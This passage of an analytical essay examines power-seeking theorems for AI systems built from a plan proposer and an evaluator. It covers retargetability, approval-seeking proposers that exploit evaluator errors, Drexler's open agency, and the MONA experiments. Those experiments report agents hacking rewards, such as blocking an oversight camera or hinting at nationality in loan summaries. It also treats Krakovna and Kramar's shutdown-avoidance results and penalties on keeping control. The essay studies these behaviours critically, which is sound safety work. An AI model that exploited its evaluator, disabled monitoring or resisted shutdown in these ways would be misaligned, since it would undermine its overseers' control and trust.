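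Making K plans rarer in the proposer's ordinary drafts hardly changes the first threshold. If the base rate is p, the threshold is (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p), which is always below one half. Cutting the base rate from three in a hundred to one in a million raises the threshold only from 0.485 to just under 0.5 (own calculation). Under pure sampling, the same cut would make power-gaining plans extremely rare for any reasonable number of drafts.

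This example isn't label-symmetric unless r is 1, because the failed searches still favour H. The three-to-one ratio nevertheless holds if no two plans have the same score and the procedure selects the top-scoring plan more than half the time under every rule. A rule then favours H only if it ranks H first. Six of the 24 rules do so, and the other 18 favour the K plans. The ratio holds even if the success rate differs between plans, say 99% when H is best and 51% when K2 is best (own argument).

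Turner and Tadepalli analyse a similar case, a *bandit problem*, in which a learner has to discover which of several actions pays best. There are five actions with fixed payoffs and 100 trials. The learner usually repeats the action with the highest estimated payoff, but with probability ε it tries one of the others at random. After the trials, it always takes the action that looks best. The chance that it ends up with the truly best action is at least

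$$1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}.$$

The researchers treat this as close to 1 and conclude that the learner favours the other four actions over the first by at least four to one, whatever its initial estimates. The bound is weaker when the learner explores less. It is 0.92 if ε is 0.1 and 0.22 if ε is 0.01, and it reaches one half at an ε of about 0.028 (own calculation).

They also expect, more generally, that a procedure will acquire the n-to-one tendency after some finite time if it approaches a procedure with that tendency as it runs longer. They don't prove this, but the example with r behaves that way, since the ratio returns well before the search becomes reliable.

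### Better exploration

Although the evaluator's skill didn't affect the ratio in the earlier examples with a fixed option set, the proposer's skill does matter, because no scoring rule can lead to a plan the proposer can't find. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with learning algorithms for Montezuma's Revenge. They imagine a reward that gives a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player is carrying at the end. Swapping two of these point values is a way to redirect the algorithm.

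DQN, an early algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, scored zero in this game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picks up the first key, which it needs to leave the first room. DQN therefore never sees the sword in another room, and changing the sword's value can't affect what it learns. Because DQN stays in the first room under every reward of this kind, it isn't retargetable away from that room.

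The next example is an algorithm that can also explore three rooms to the right, where there is a sword. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Exchanging the two values makes it leave to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable. The example supports a stronger conclusion, because the player can finish with both items. If both have positive values, together they are worth more than the key alone, so a perfect maximiser would leave the room even if the values were not exchanged (own argument).

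When the agent can reach the whole level, the key's reward can be swapped with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet. Turner and Tadepalli prove that an agent that maximises this reward favours leaving the first room by at least three to one. They think an algorithm such as Go-Explore comes closer to such an agent, because it discovers many more of the possible endings and remembers how to get back to them. They speculate from this comparison that learning and planning algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more impressive. The argument is semi-formal and relies on other people's results for the two algorithms, not on an experiment that swapped the rewards.

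In the four-plan example, the share of rules that favor keeping the resources likewise rises from zero to three quarters as a proposer that could find only H learns to find K1, K2 and K3 too. Adding those plans to a fixed menu has the same effect. But whether the share rises or falls depends on which plans the better search finds. If it also found nine new ways to finish the task and hand the resources back, each with its own score, a K plan would come first under only 3/13 of the rules, about 23% (own calculation).

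Redirecting a search is also harder when the new target is harder to reach. Turner and Tadepalli describe a reward of 1 for the starting position in Montezuma's Revenge and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there, but most fail if the reward moves to the end of the game. Swapping the two positions' rewards doesn't make the end as easy to reach as the start.

The same applies to written plans. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and only one of the roughly one million combinations is best. If each correct decision raises the score, a proposer can change one decision at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the best plan within 21 scored drafts. If the score rises only when all 20 decisions are right, the scores of failed drafts don't show which decisions to change, and 100 random drafts have about a one in 10,000 chance of including the best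 plan (own calculation). A plan to keep the resources might need access rights, a bank account and a supplier before its score rises at all. A hand-back plan that improves a little with each revision would then be much easier to find, and the count of rules could favour H even with a very good evaluator.

### Planning one part at a time

A planner can search without scoring every possible plan. In a forum discussion of how agents plan, one participant described a trip to the grocery store. The shopper knows there are a dozen stores, so they can choose one later. Their calendar is full, so they first look for a free time, ideally near the end of the day because frozen food has to go straight home. The shopper settles the tightest constraint first, which rules out most of the alternatives, and never compares complete plans.

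This kind of planning can be thorough without being label-symmetric, because the result depends on which question the proposer considers first. If the prompt contains a fixed date for returning the resources, and the proposer treats that date as the tightest constraint, it discards the K plans before considering their scores, so the result is H under every scoring rule.

If the proposer instead starts by choosing between "hand back" and "keep", it must put some value on keeping before it has worked out how to use the resources. With the scores 9, 5, 4 and 2, the method of estimation matters a great deal (own calculation):

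| How the proposer values "keep" | Rules for keeping | Rules for handing back | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its best use | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| By the average of its three uses | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| By its worst use | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The first method gives the same result as comparing all four plans. The third reverses the ratio, even though the proposer relies heavily on the scores. The proof needs a symmetry in which exchanging the scores of H and K1 turns one decision into the other. The grouping breaks that symmetry because K1 belongs to a group of three and H stands alone.

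Real planners solve subproblems, which removes one reason for assuming that the theorem applies but doesn't refute it. Anyone defending the three-to-one ratio has to argue that the planner's shortcuts still usually lead it to the highest-scoring plan, or at least that they aren't biased against K plans. Solving subproblems could also favor K plans. If many tasks include a step such as "secure the funding", a planner may learn to put that step first and reuse the same solution, whatever the final goal.

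### Optimising for approval

So far the evaluator's scores have stood for its preferences. A separate criticism concerns scores that contain errors. Turner has argued against designs in which one component proposes plans and aims only for a high score from another. Such a proposer searches for anything that raises the score, including the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the proposer aims for a high estimate and has no reason to prefer plans that actually produce diamonds.

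He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about how his mother would rate his plans. As the second child gets to know her better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and tends to overrate plans to spend time near the gym. He starts to work a little less and visit the gym more. The two children behave alike when young, but their behavior differs more as the second child gets better at predicting her ratings.

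Turner later clarified that his objection applies only to processes where the grade is the main or only thing the proposer pursues, not to every process that includes a grader. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, because he isn't looking for errors in his own judgement. It also doesn't apply to a proposer that writes without regard to the evaluator, though selecting from a very large number of its drafts can still favour overrated plans.

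In the earlier example, a fallible evaluator misreads one K plan in ten and scores it above H. With two random drafts, the chance of selecting a K plan was below 1%. Suppose the proposer instead deliberately tries N different K plans and submits the one the evaluator scores highest alongside H. The proposer's ordinary 3% rate of writing K plans then no longer matters, and the chance that at least one is misread, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.9^N. That is 0.52 for seven plans, 0.88 for twenty and 0.99 for forty-four (own calculation).

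A plan can fool the evaluator without gaining power. If the evaluator overrated plans that hand back the money, the same search would produce a bad plan that returned all of it. Search leads to power when the evaluator overrates power-gaining plans, or when controlling the evaluator is itself a way to get a high score. Turner gives an example of the second case, in which a plan impairs its graders' judgement so that they give it an enormous score.

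One remedy is to make the evaluator more capable along with the proposer, since judging a plan is usually easier than writing one. Turner doubts that judging stays easier when the proposer knows how the evaluator works and wants only a high grade. A critic replied that the evaluator can make errors as long as the proposer can't exploit them. The critic also pointed out that the alternative, an AI that cares about diamonds directly, can go wrong in a similar way, because its training might have taught it to value clear quartz or pictures of diamonds.

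The two sides disagree mainly about how large an error has to be before it matters. Turner thinks that directly held goals can be somewhat wrong and still lead to acceptable results, while a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin a search for the highest grade. The critic thinks that an AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal just as hard. He also doesn't think that comparing two or three plans instead of all of them is automatically safe, because somebody still has to ask how the proposer came up with them. That seems the right question for a one-shot choice, and inspecting the evaluator alone can't answer it.

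### Does dividing the work help?

In a 2022 review of alignment proposals, Soares considers a proposal to split AI into separate services, none of which pursues its own goals for the future. He expects that either the services will lack the core of intelligence and be too weak to matter, or one of them will have "enough AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to bring back the whole alignment problem. His reply is addressed to an imaginary version of Drexler, and he warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one.

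In this case, his second possibility is that the proposer does all the dangerous searching. The combined procedure p(X | u) partly supports him, because it does not matter which component does the searching. If the final choice depends on the scores in the required way, the ratio is the same for a single agent as for a separate proposer and evaluator.

Drexler's open agency model allows arbitrarily capable components. He relies on them being diverse and independent rather than weak, and argues that collusion between highly capable systems is fragile under conditions that are quite natural to set up. A critic that would gain nothing from a bad plan has no reason to help the proposer get it approved.

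Independent critics can make the search much harder. Suppose a K plan beats H only if three critics all misread it, and each independently misreads one plan in ten. Only one K plan in a thousand gets through. A proposer that tries twenty of them succeeds about 2% of the time, compared with 88% against a single critic, and it needs about 693 tries for an even chance. Each additional critic multiplies the necessary search by roughly ten (own calculation). If the critics were trained on the same data and make the same mistakes, the second and third may add almost no protection.

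A drawback of adding proposers is that it can shift the choice towards plans that keep the resources. Suppose several searchers each independently find the top-scoring plan with probability 0.3, and the evaluator compares all their submissions. With one searcher, all 24 rules favour H. With two, the top plan reaches the menu 51% of the time, and 18 rules favour the K plans (own calculation). Diversity among proposers is desirable because it makes it more likely that one of them finds the best plan, but in this example the best plan usually keeps the resources.

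The argument about collusion also leaves a gap, because a proposer can exploit a critic without the critic's cooperation. If the proposer can predict well what the critic will approve, it can fool even an honest critic that has never communicated with it. Drexler's case is therefore stronger against collusion among the components than against a single proposer that has learned what the others will approve.

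A researcher working on a related architecture accepted that one component would have the dangerous ability, and proposed directing it with formal specifications and checking its designs against them mathematically. This would address careless grading only to the extent that the specification captures what people want and the world model behind it is accurate. The architecture would also remain retargetable, intentionally, because a different specification would redirect the same search.

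One way to keep the benefit of separation is for developers to fix the proposer before choosing the evaluator, never show it the evaluator's scores, and never retrain it on which plans won. The system would then be sampling plans again, and a low base rate would give real protection. Soares's first possibility would also become a serious drawback, since the system would lose the feedback that would have helped it find unusually good plans. The separation may also be incomplete, because a language model that has read a great deal about what people approve of can guess many of the scores without seeing any (own argument).

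Soares's second objection is about competition. He expects AI systems without this division to become dangerous before people using the divided ones can do anything about it. This is a forecast about how quickly different kinds of AI will develop, which the theorems don't address.

### Telling exploitation from power-gaining

It is easier to find evidence that a system exploits its score than evidence that it gains power by doing so. Carey's hopping robot exploited an error in its reward by falling over, but this gained it no resources and removed most of its options. The chess agents that altered the board are a closer example of gaining power, since they took control of something the rules did not allow them to control, but no separate evaluator chose among their plans.

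An experiment on proposers would need to vary the scores. Researchers could let a model revise its plans using the evaluator's grades, and record how often the winning plan keeps control of the resources. They would then swap the scores of H and K2 and repeat the whole process, including any training. A third group of runs without feedback would give the base rate. People who had not seen the grades would judge the winning plans to find out whether each won on its merits or because the evaluator misread it.

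In the partial-search example, if the search succeeds 60% of the time, a K plan wins in about 61% of runs under the original scores and in about 1% after the exchange. A proposer that ignores the scores would produce K plans in 3% of runs under both sets of scores. One that had learned an earlier evaluator's preferences and never updated them might produce K plans in nearly every run under both sets (own calculation). Fifty runs under each set would usually be enough to tell these three proposers apart.

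## Does it matter whether the evaluator scores finished outcomes or future options?

Every plan so far has been a *complete plan*, one that specifies its final outcome. H hands the resources back, and each K plan puts them to one stated use. A *partial plan* leaves some choices open, like the entry "keep the money and decide later" that could have appeared on the finance department's form. Real menus probably contain many partial plans, since nobody can write out a whole drug programme in advance. To score a partial plan, the evaluator has to make an assumption about the later choices, and this assumption can change which plan scores highest.

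### Handing back or keeping control

Suppose the menu has two short entries. "Hand back" leads to H. "Keep control" leads to a position from which someone will later pick K1, K2 or K3. The scores of the four outcomes are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the evaluator knows them. Handing back is worth 0.5 on average. The value of keeping control depends on what the evaluator assumes about the later choice (own calculation):

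| Assumption about the later choice | Average score of keeping control | Chance that keeping control wins |
|---|---|---|
| The worst of the three uses | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| A random use | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| One use, which the plan must name now | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| The best of the three uses | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| The best of the three uses, or handing back after all | 0.80 | 7/8 |

The fourth row gives the same chance as a menu that lists all four complete plans. In the third row, the proposer names a use without looking at the scores, so the menu is the same as {H, K1}. If the proposer searched for the best use before naming it, the chance would return to 3/4.

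The random-use row depends on the scores being distributed symmetrically around their average. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, where most outcomes score low and a few score very high, the average of three uses beats H about 58% of the time (own calculation).

The last row may be the most realistic, because someone who keeps the resources this week can usually still return them next week. Keeping control then never scores lower than handing the resources back. The two options tie when H is the best outcome, and the 7/8 figure assumes that the evaluator breaks ties at random. A small penalty for waiting would settle those ties in favour of H and bring the chance of keeping control back down to about 3/4.

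### Who makes the later choice

Open options raise a plan's score only if someone will later choose among them by the evaluator's scoring rule, or by one that tends to agree with it. Suppose the later choice follows the evaluator's rule with probability c and is otherwise random. A plan that keeps control is then worth 0.5 + 0.25c on average, which is also its chance of winning (own calculation). If a successor with unrelated preferences makes the later choice, c is 0 and the plan loses its advantage.

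An evaluator can be wrong about how its successor will choose. If it assumes that its own rule will decide the later choice, it keeps control three quarters of the time. If the later choice is in fact random, its average score is 0.60. Had it assumed a random choice from the start, it would have scored 0.64 and kept control only half the time (own calculation). The mistake lowers the average score only slightly, but it leaves the resources much more often with a successor that doesn't follow the evaluator's rule.

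Leaving the use open also adds nothing when the menu lists every complete plan and the evaluator knows all the scores, because choosing K2 now is as good as keeping control and choosing K2 later. An open choice helps when the proposer has left out the best use, or when the evaluator will learn something in the meantime. If the evaluator can't tell the three uses apart until it has run a trial, naming one now is worth 0.5 on average, while waiting for the results is worth 0.75 (own calculation).

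### Scoring the position a plan leaves behind

The averages of 0.75 and 0.5 equal the POWER of the two positions, because POWER averages the best attainable result over many scoring rules. An evaluator with one known rule needs only the best result attainable from each position under that rule. For a quarter of rules, comparing these results favours handing back.

An evaluator that scored positions by POWER itself would keep control every time, since 0.75 is more than 0.5. Someone could build such an evaluator unintentionally. A checklist that gives points for "preserves flexibility" or "leaves us well placed for the next phase" rewards open options regardless of what anyone wants to do with them (own argument). We can predict what such an evaluator will select without a theorem about most scoring rules.

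Turner and colleagues prove that a state's POWER can't exceed the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, and that it reaches this ceiling if the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. With four outcomes and uniform scores, the ceiling is 0.8, so a plan that keeps the resources and the option of returning them already gives the agent the highest possible POWER (own calculation).

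If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With a discount rate γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, compared with the gap of 0.25 when resources can't be recovered after they are handed back. So if people can be relied on to lend the resources again on request, returning them between tasks reduces POWER very little when γ is close to 1.

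### When repeated selections form a policy

A partial plan needs another decision once it has run. If the system calls the proposer and evaluator again each time, the series of selections forms a policy. In state s, with menu M(s), the evaluator selects the plan that attains

$$\max_{p\in M(s)}\Big(g(s,p)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big).$$

Here g(s, p) is what plan p achieves in this round, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and V(s′) is the evaluator's estimate of what later rounds will add. If V is the best attainable value under the same scoring rule, and the menu always contains a best next step, then the series of selections is an optimal policy, by a standard result in dynamic programming. The theorems for Markov decision processes then apply to the series if their other conditions hold, such as a finite environment and a copy of the hand-back options among the others.

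An evaluator that forgets every earlier round can still carry out a long strategy if the state shows what it needs to know, such as who controls the bank account, because an optimal policy in an MDP depends only on the current state. Drexler's advice to use systems without memory stops an evaluator from recalling a plan, but it doesn't undo the situation that earlier steps created. An analysis of a single selection without memory therefore applies to a series only if each selection ignores what later ones could do.

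The theorems stop applying when one of three things is missing.

The proofs use one reward function for the whole sequence. If each round has a new evaluator with unrelated scores, the series has no single rule to optimise. If the evaluators also lack foresight, the series tends to end in whichever state is hardest to leave. Suppose that each week a new evaluator compares handing the resources back with keeping them for another week, looks no further ahead, and is equally likely to prefer either. If handing them back is final, the chance that the system still has the resources after five weeks is 1/32. If instead keeping them for the first week makes them impossible to recover, the chance is 1/2 (own calculation).

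If V is zero, the evaluator gives no credit for later rounds. Turner and colleagues point out that with a discount rate of zero and identically distributed rewards, two first moves are equally likely to be optimal, even if one gives access to more of the environment. In our example, keeping control wins half the time if the position "in control, undecided" has its own score, but handing back always wins if unfinished work scores nothing.

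Keeping control is valuable only for the options that the proposer will later offer. If the proposer will suggest just two of the three uses, and the evaluator knows this, the chance that keeping control wins falls from 3/4 to 2/3. A long strategy also needs its next step to appear in every set of proposals. If each set independently has a 0.9 chance of including that step, the chance that ten sets in a row do is 0.35 (own calculation).

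When these conditions hold, a series of selections conveys more information than a single one, as does repeated feedback to a proposer. Choosing one draft from each of ten menus of 16 conveys up to 40 bits, while choosing one from a single menu of all 160 conveys up to 7.3 (own calculation).

### Training on approval of single steps

An evaluator with no foresight would reject most useful projects, since their early stages achieve little. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, looked for a way to supply foresight without also rewarding long strategies that nobody understands. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

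$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA doesn't, so the agent gets no credit for a step that makes a later reward easier to obtain unless the overseer already thinks the step is a good one.

The researchers were trying to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy and at least two of its steps are needed together. They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks:

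| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a coding problem, then code that passes them | The agent repeated one trivial test and wrote code that passed it | The agent wrote varied tests and mostly sound code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | The agent hinted at nationality through the tone of the summary | The agent wrote neutral summaries |
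| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | The agent blocked the camera with a box and scored twice | The agent pushed one box in |

In the first two tasks, the agents were Gemini 1.5 Flash language models, and both kinds of training used the same rewards for each step. On the coding task, the MONA agent earned less training reward than the other agent but did better on tests it never saw. For the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The other agent scored higher, but its results fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality in otherwise identical applications.

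The camera task is the closest to a choice about control. Moving a box in front of the camera is a partial plan. It earns nothing by itself and is valuable only because it removes a check that would have ended the game after one box, which lets the agent continue. The agent blocked the camera more often as the researchers increased the number of steps ahead it optimised. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the project's released data from neural-network training, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none.

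MONA removes a reason to prepare a cheat, but it doesn't penalise the preparation. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked co-author David Lindner why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests anyway, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the language model grading the tests slightly favoured thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Once the later reward no longer counts, a small bias in the evaluator can therefore determine which tests the agent writes, much as a small penalty for waiting breaks a tie between handing back control and keeping it.

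### What the overseer's foresight brings back

The protection depends on the foresight coming from the overseer's judgement. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced that judgement with an actual result. A separate, fixed model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the agent's reward depended on how that decision turned out. The agent learned to sway the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

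This weakens the case for relying on a change of evaluator between rounds. The agent did not control the later choice, but it could influence whoever made it. In the four-plan example, a proposer that gets credit for the final result could suggest keeping the resources and attaching a memo that makes K2 look attractive to the next evaluator (own argument).

Very good foresight causes trouble too. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value an optimal policy would go on to collect, choosing one step at a time gives an optimal policy for the whole task. They present this as good news about performance. But it also means that a system built from single approvals can behave exactly like the agents in the power-seeking theorems. Suppose the overseer judges outcomes by the scoring rule and credits keeping control only with uses it can imagine. The number of rules,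 out of 24, under which it approves of keeping control rises with its imagination (own calculation):

| Uses the overseer can imagine | Rules that favour keeping control |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 12 |
| Two | 16 |
| All three | 18 |

Filan put a related objection to Lindner, which he took from the researcher Richard Ngo. A person who approves the first paragraph of a book does so by imagining the finished book. If they imagine a bestseller and don't notice that it will be propaganda, they reward the first step of a long plan they wouldn't have wanted. Lindner generally expects preparations for a cheat to look odd to a human overseer and so score lower than ordinary work. That seems reasonable for blocking a camera, but it is less reassuring for keeping a budget or an access right, which looks like ordinary prudence in most organisations.

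Asking for better forecasts may not help. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market about how well an action will turn out. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without having any reason to say why. In the safest and most restrictive form of approval they list, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them complete the task themselves.

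Nobody has yet shown that an imperfect, learned overseer can supply enough foresight to be useful without bringing the cheating back. Heath trained simple classifiers to give approval in the camera task. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the released MONA data. An agent that fails this often has few opportunities to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval prevents cheating. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and ran most settings only once.

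### Drexler's incremental actions

Carrying out a plan in increments, as Drexler recommends, limits the damage from any one mistake. It also produces the partial plans and repeated selections that the MDP theorems require. Whether increments reduce the tendency to keep control depends on how the evaluators score each one.

Working in increments helps most when each increment has to be complete in itself and any unspent money is returned at the end. Under this rule, a proposal to "keep control" has to be a complete plan that states what the control is for. The rule suits a project that can borrow the same equipment again next month. A drug programme that has to keep cell cultures alive between experiments can't follow it, so its evaluators will have to judge partial plans.

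Using diverse evaluators, as Drexler prefers, also helps because no evaluator is guaranteed to make the next choice. But if they all learn from the same people's feedback, their scoring rules may agree so closely that c is near 1 and the series behaves as if a single evaluator had made every choice. The critics would have to be independent of each other across rounds as well as within each round.

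The size of each step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in one step. They accept that this could severely limit a very capable system. Smaller steps are easier to check, but each one achieves less, so more of its score has to come from the evaluator's view of what it makes possible later.

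## What does a result about most scoring rules say about one real evaluator?

The three-to-one ratio comes from counting the ways to assign four scores to H, K1, K2 and K3. A working system has one evaluator with one scoring rule, and that rule either puts a K plan first or doesn't. A forecast about this evaluator must account for how likely its designers were to end up with each of the 24 rules.

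Turner and colleagues compare an orbit to a group of voters, with one vote for each permuted rule, but acknowledge in a footnote that some rules may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we usually know something about it.

If w(u′) is the probability that the designers end up with rule u′, then

$$P(\text{a K plan wins})=\sum_{u'\in\mathrm{orbit}(u)} w(u')\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a K plan ranks first under }u'],$$

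where the last factor is 1 if a K plan ranks first and 0 otherwise. The count sets every weight to 1/24. Suppose instead that the designers want H to score 9 and the K plans to score 5, 4 and 2, and that they make different kinds of mistake (own calculation):

| How the actual rule comes about | Chance that a K plan ranks first |
|---|---|
| Exactly as intended | 0 |
| As intended nine times in ten, otherwise any of the 24 rules at random | 0.075 |
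| The intended rule with two neighbouring scores exchanged | 1/3 |
| The intended rule with any two scores exchanged | 1/2 |
| Any of the 24 rules at random | 3/4 |

The orbit is the same in all five rows. The weights can also raise the chance above 3/4. If the designers deliberately score plans by how much the machines will produce over the next five years, H may lose to every K plan even though the scores contain no mistake (own argument).

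### Could the evaluator easily have had other values?

An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad therefore looks for a further claim that would make the count of permutations relevant, and suggests that an agent that prefers to be shut down does so by luck. It could easily have ended up with permuted values, most of which would have made it avoid shutdown. Anyone who trains many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

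He rejects this with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents, genes and upbringing, he might in some sense have had these values reversed, but he doesn't think this could easily have happened. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. A crime now ranks first in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four actions (own calculation), the same share as for the K plans. But adding these crimes to the list hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

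Thorstad assumes an agent with a significant though imperfect ability to learn values, trained in reasonably well-chosen environments. The model in the 2021 theorems includes neither learning nor a training environment, so we can't use it to work out which permutations such an agent might have ended up with.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that designers aim for good reward functions, but add that it "may be hard" to specify ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. This reply can be made stronger for a menu of plans, because a K plan can win if the evaluator overrates just one of them, even if its values aren't reversed. Suppose the evaluator has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring any given K plan above H. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one K plan beats H is 3% with three K plans and 63% with a hundred (own calculation). If a single misunderstanding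 causes all the errors, the chance stays at 1% however many K plans there are.

The number of bad options matters when the evaluator judges each one separately. Thorstad's example is persuasive because whatever keeps him from robbing the old lady also keeps him from blackmailing her. To show that language models have a similar understanding, he asked GPT-4o to play a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused.

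One conversation about an extreme plan is weak evidence about less obvious ones. An evaluator could reject a plan that would cause mass tumours but approve a proposal to keep some machines in case the next project needs them, because that seems prudent. Still, researchers can measure how correlated an evaluator's errors are, whereas a count of permutations gives the same answer for every evaluator.

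### Penalising control directly

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An evaluator can treat power the same way by scoring what a plan achieves and then subtracting a fixed penalty c if the plan keeps control of the resources.

Under the original scoring rule, H scores 5 and K2 scores 9 − c, so the evaluator hands the resources back once c is greater than 4. For all 24 ways to assign the scores before the penalty, the count is (own calculation):

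| Penalty on every K plan | Rules that favour the K plans | Rules that favour H |
|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 18 | 6 |
| between 4 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| between 5 and 7 | 6 | 18 |
| above 7 | 0 | 24 |

The swap argument fails because the penalty stays with the K plans when the other scores move. If H and K2 exchange their scores of 5 and 9, the penalty c still applies to K2 but not to H, so the evaluator is no longer label-symmetric.

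Permuting the final scores, with the penalty included, could restore the symmetry. If c is 10, the final scores under the original rule are 5 for H, −8 for K1, −1 for K2 and −6 for K3. A K plan comes first in 18 of the 24 permutations of these scores. The three-to-one ratio therefore holds for that orbit, but most of the rules in it penalise handing the resources back, which is the opposite of what the designers built (own calculation).

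A penalty also limits the effect of adding more K plans. Let the scores of H and n K plans be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let c lie in the same range. The chance that a K plan wins is then (own calculation)

$$\frac{n}{n+1}-c+\frac{c^{\,n+1}}{n+1}.$$

With a penalty of c = 0.5, the probability that a K plan wins is 0.27 with three K plans and 0.49 with a hundred. It never exceeds 1 − c, because no K plan can outscore H when H scores more than 1 − c. Without a penalty, one of the hundred K plans would win 99% of the time.

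All this requires the evaluator to recognise K plans. If each K plan has an independent 10% chance of being overlooked, and the penalty on those it recognises is above 7, a K plan wins 10% of the time under the original scores and 14% on average over the 24 rules (own calculation). A proposer that searches for high scores will look for exactly the plans that the evaluator overlooks. The penalty would also lower the scores of useful plans, such as a drug programme that must keep its laboratory running between experiments.

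Tarsney considers agents that dislike power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it as likely to like power as to dislike it, so it might still choose power more often than not. In the four-plan example, if the K plans are equally likely to get a penalty or a bonus of 6, a K plan wins 62.5% of the time, falling to 50% if the penalty or bonus is 10 (own calculation). But designers who add a penalty on purpose have chosen its sign, so the assumption of ignorance no longer fits.

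### Rules that fit the training

Developers usually test evaluators before relying on them and discard those that behave badly. This leaves a smaller set of possible scoring rules than the full orbit. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study the corresponding set for an agent that acts step by step. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent takes the best action in each training state.

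Quite different goals can be compatible with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end could have learned either to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further new states. Training does not determine these states' rewards, so permuting the rewards produces other goals that fit the training equally well. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can keep returning to some of the other states. If the agent cares enough about later rewards, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that of every state the agent can keep returning to.

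Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit therefore makes staying on optimal. If n states are suitable for such a swap, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals. As the discount rate approaches 1, more of the states it can revisit become suitable, and this minimum share rises.

The result depends on several assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list for future work to relax:

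- The agent learns a goal during training, and this goal is a random draw from the compatible ones, all equally likely.
- The environment is finite, rewards are never negative, and the discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training.

If the agent plans ahead in training, the proof also requires that the unseen state can't be reached from any training state. Otherwise, raising that state's reward could make going there better than what the agent did in training (own argument).

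The ban on negative rewards excludes a penalty written as a negative number. Adding a constant to make every reward positive would change the agent's incentives, because the agent would collect the constant once if it shut down and many times if it carried on (own argument).

For a choice among plans, handing back the resources corresponds to shutdown, but it is unlikely to be new to the evaluator. Suppose that training has taught the evaluator to rank H above some of the K plans and has left the remaining comparisons open. These are the rules that still fit (own calculation):

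| K plans known to rank below H | Compatible rules | Compatible rules that favour the K plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 |
| One | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 8 | 2 |
| All three | 6 | 0 |

In general, if there are n K plans and training has covered j of them, a K plan comes first under (n − j)/(n + 1) of the compatible rules. If training has covered 900 of 1,000 K plans, that share is still about 10% (own calculation).

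This calculation treats each comparison as a separate lesson, and Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of a random draw does much the same for unseen states. The agent in CoinRun seems to have learned a more general lesson, to go to the end of the level. An evaluator that learned "return what people lent you" would reject the other hundred K plans too. If it had learned only to reject plans that mention a bank account, it might accept a plan to keep the machines. Counting the rules that fit the evaluator's training doesn't show which lesson it learned.

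Turner also now considers the theorems' focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame", and thinks the later results on retargetable procedures have a better chance of applying to realistic agents and training. In a note on his older explanation of the theorems, he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. In his view, reward changes an AI during training but need not become what it pursues. When someone asked why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner, he answered that such research was "more useful than nothing", but that he didn't expect it to determine whether anyone solves alignment.

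His criticism applies less directly to a system that calculates scores and picks the highest, because that system maximises the evaluator's scores by construction, however the evaluator was trained. But those scores may differ from the reward that the developers used in training, so the reward is not a reliable guide to which plan the system will choose (own argument).

### Drawing desires at random

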